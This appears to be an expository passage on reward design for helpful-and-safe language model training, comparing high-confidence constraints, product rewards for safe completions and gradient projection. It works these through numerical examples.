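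Training under a limit doesn't prove that the finished model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes this criticism of Safe RLHF and requires the limit to hold with high probability. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of answers are unsafe, a developer who tests 1,000 independent prompts can accept at most 38 unsafe answers, or 3.8%. The result applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the test prompts.

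A limit on average safety also permits very unsafe answers. In the three-answer example, a policy that gives full instructions 60% of the time and refuses otherwise has an average safety of 0.4. If every answer had to score at least 0.4, full instructions would not be allowed, and the most capable policy would always give the partial answer. Du and colleagues explain that researchers usually limit the average because a limit on every possible response is hard to enforce with a neural network.

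### Multiplying the scores of each response

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, uses the product reward mentioned earlier. For response i, Yuan and colleagues write it as

rᵢ = hᵢ·sᵢ,

where hᵢ is helpfulness and sᵢ is safety. In the three-answer example, the partial answer wins with 0.16, because full instructions and a bare refusal both earn zero. A refusal with useful alternatives can do better still, since a helpfulness of 0.3 and a safety of 1 earn 0.3.

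Multiplication alone doesn't produce this preference. A coin flip between full instructions and a refusal has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), whose product is 0.25, so multiplying the averages would favour the coin flip. The two calculations differ by a covariance:

average of h·s = (average h)·(average s) + covariance of h and s.

For the coin flip, the covariance is −0.25, which cancels the first term. OpenAI's reward therefore favours policies that are helpful and safe in the same response.

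Successful training of this kind may look like a failure on a plot of average scores. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and β is 0.05, training on the product raises the share of partial answers from 33% to 92%, but both average scores fall from 0.47 to 0.41. Training with equal weights instead lowers the share of partial answers to 6%. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) examines when training on a combined reward improves each objective to first order. If training can adjust every answer's probability separately, an objective initially rises when its score has a positive covariance with the combined reward. In this example, the covariance is slightly negative for both objectives.

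The trade-off between the two scores under the product also depends on their current values. When helpfulness is 0.9 and safety is 0.5, raising safety by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the product, while raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds only 0.05, so improving the lower score has more effect. Rescaling a score doesn't change which response ranks highest, but adding a constant to it can. The reverse is true of a weighted sum with fixed weights.

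A developer can control the balance by changing the exponents in hᵃ·sᵇ. For positive scores, maximizing this product is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of logarithms. The earlier paper by Neussel and Stein proves that smooth transformations of losses preserve supported points in every problem if and only if they are increasing and convex. For scores, the transformations must be increasing and concave, as the logarithm is. When the developer applies the rule to each model's average scores, varying the exponents can therefore select every positive-scoring model that a weighted sum can, plus some others such as model 2. It can still miss some Pareto optimal models. If model 2 scored (0.42, 0.42), it would still be Pareto optimal, but with equal exponents its product of 0.176 would be below the 0.18 of models 1 and 3, and unequal exponents would favor one of those two.

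In OpenAI's controlled comparison, safe-completion training raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than one point on the four-point scale. Yuan and colleagues found that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe than those of the refusal-trained models. A graded safety score would encourage this, because an answer with a minor violation still earns part of the reward. But the two models' entire safety-training procedures differed, including the example answers used before reinforcement learning. Nobody trained an otherwise identical model on a weighted sum, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores.

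Multiplying the two objectives doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety either. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) used safety times helpfulness as the reward with two training algorithms. On language-learning prompts, one model scored 0.990 for safety and 3.990 for helpfulness, while the other scored 0.825 and 4.706. The less safe model had the higher combined score, 3.884 against 3.650.

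Zeros can also remove useful distinctions. If every sampled answer has a safety score of 0, they all get a reward of 0, and group-based training can't favor the one closest to being acceptable. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training models to reason, multiplies its main quality score by penalty factors that always stay above zero, so one bad category can't erase the whole reward. If safety were handled this way, a sufficiently helpful but clearly unsafe answer could again score higher than a safe one.

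Some developers keep the weighted sum but give safety a very large weight. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward for models that process images and text, with separate terms for safety, helpfulness, needless refusals and efficiency. In early experiments with nearly equal weights on safety and needless refusals, the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying unsafely. The final version gives safety a much larger weight. A larger weight can make the model favour safety, but in the three-answer example no weight makes the partial answer score highest.

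### Removing conflicts between gradients

Gradient projection changes the training step instead of the reward. SAVeR², as mentioned earlier, removes the part of a safety update that would lower the reasoning reward, here written c. When the inner product ∇s·∇c is negative, Sun and colleagues replace ∇s with

g = ∇s − (∇s·∇c/‖∇c‖²)·∇c,

which is the closest direction to ∇s that doesn't lower c to first order. If ∇c = (1, 0) and ∇s = (−0.6, 0.8), for example, g is (0, 0.8). The full update direction is g + k·∇c, where k sets the strength of reasoning training.

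The guarantee covers only first-order changes, so a finite step can still lower c if c is nonlinear. If the gradient of c changes by at most L per unit of distance, Sun and colleagues bound the total decrease in c by L/2 times the sum of the squared step lengths. Taking twice as many steps of half the length halves this bound. The guarantee also assumes ∇c represents all the reasoning the developer wants to protect. But Sun and colleagues keep the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient, in order to preserve more of that gradient, so ∇c may omit the examples most at risk.

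Projection favours capability over safety. With exact gradients, a small step along g + k·∇c raises c at a rate of at least k·‖∇c‖², so training can settle only where ∇c is zero. In the middle of a smooth front, ∇s and ∇c point in opposite directions, so g is zero and the remaining step, k·∇c, moves towards the capability end. Changing k alters the speed of this movement but doesn't remove the bias. A balanced result depends on stopping early, on gradient noise, or on finding changes that improve safety without reducing capability.

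Those changes may be common in models that start well below the front. With projection, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 93.1 on MATH-500 and 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 90.6 and 32.5 without it. It also did slightly better on two safety tests and clearly better on a third. But its LiveCodeBench score was 39.8 before safety training, so it still lost about six points even with projection.
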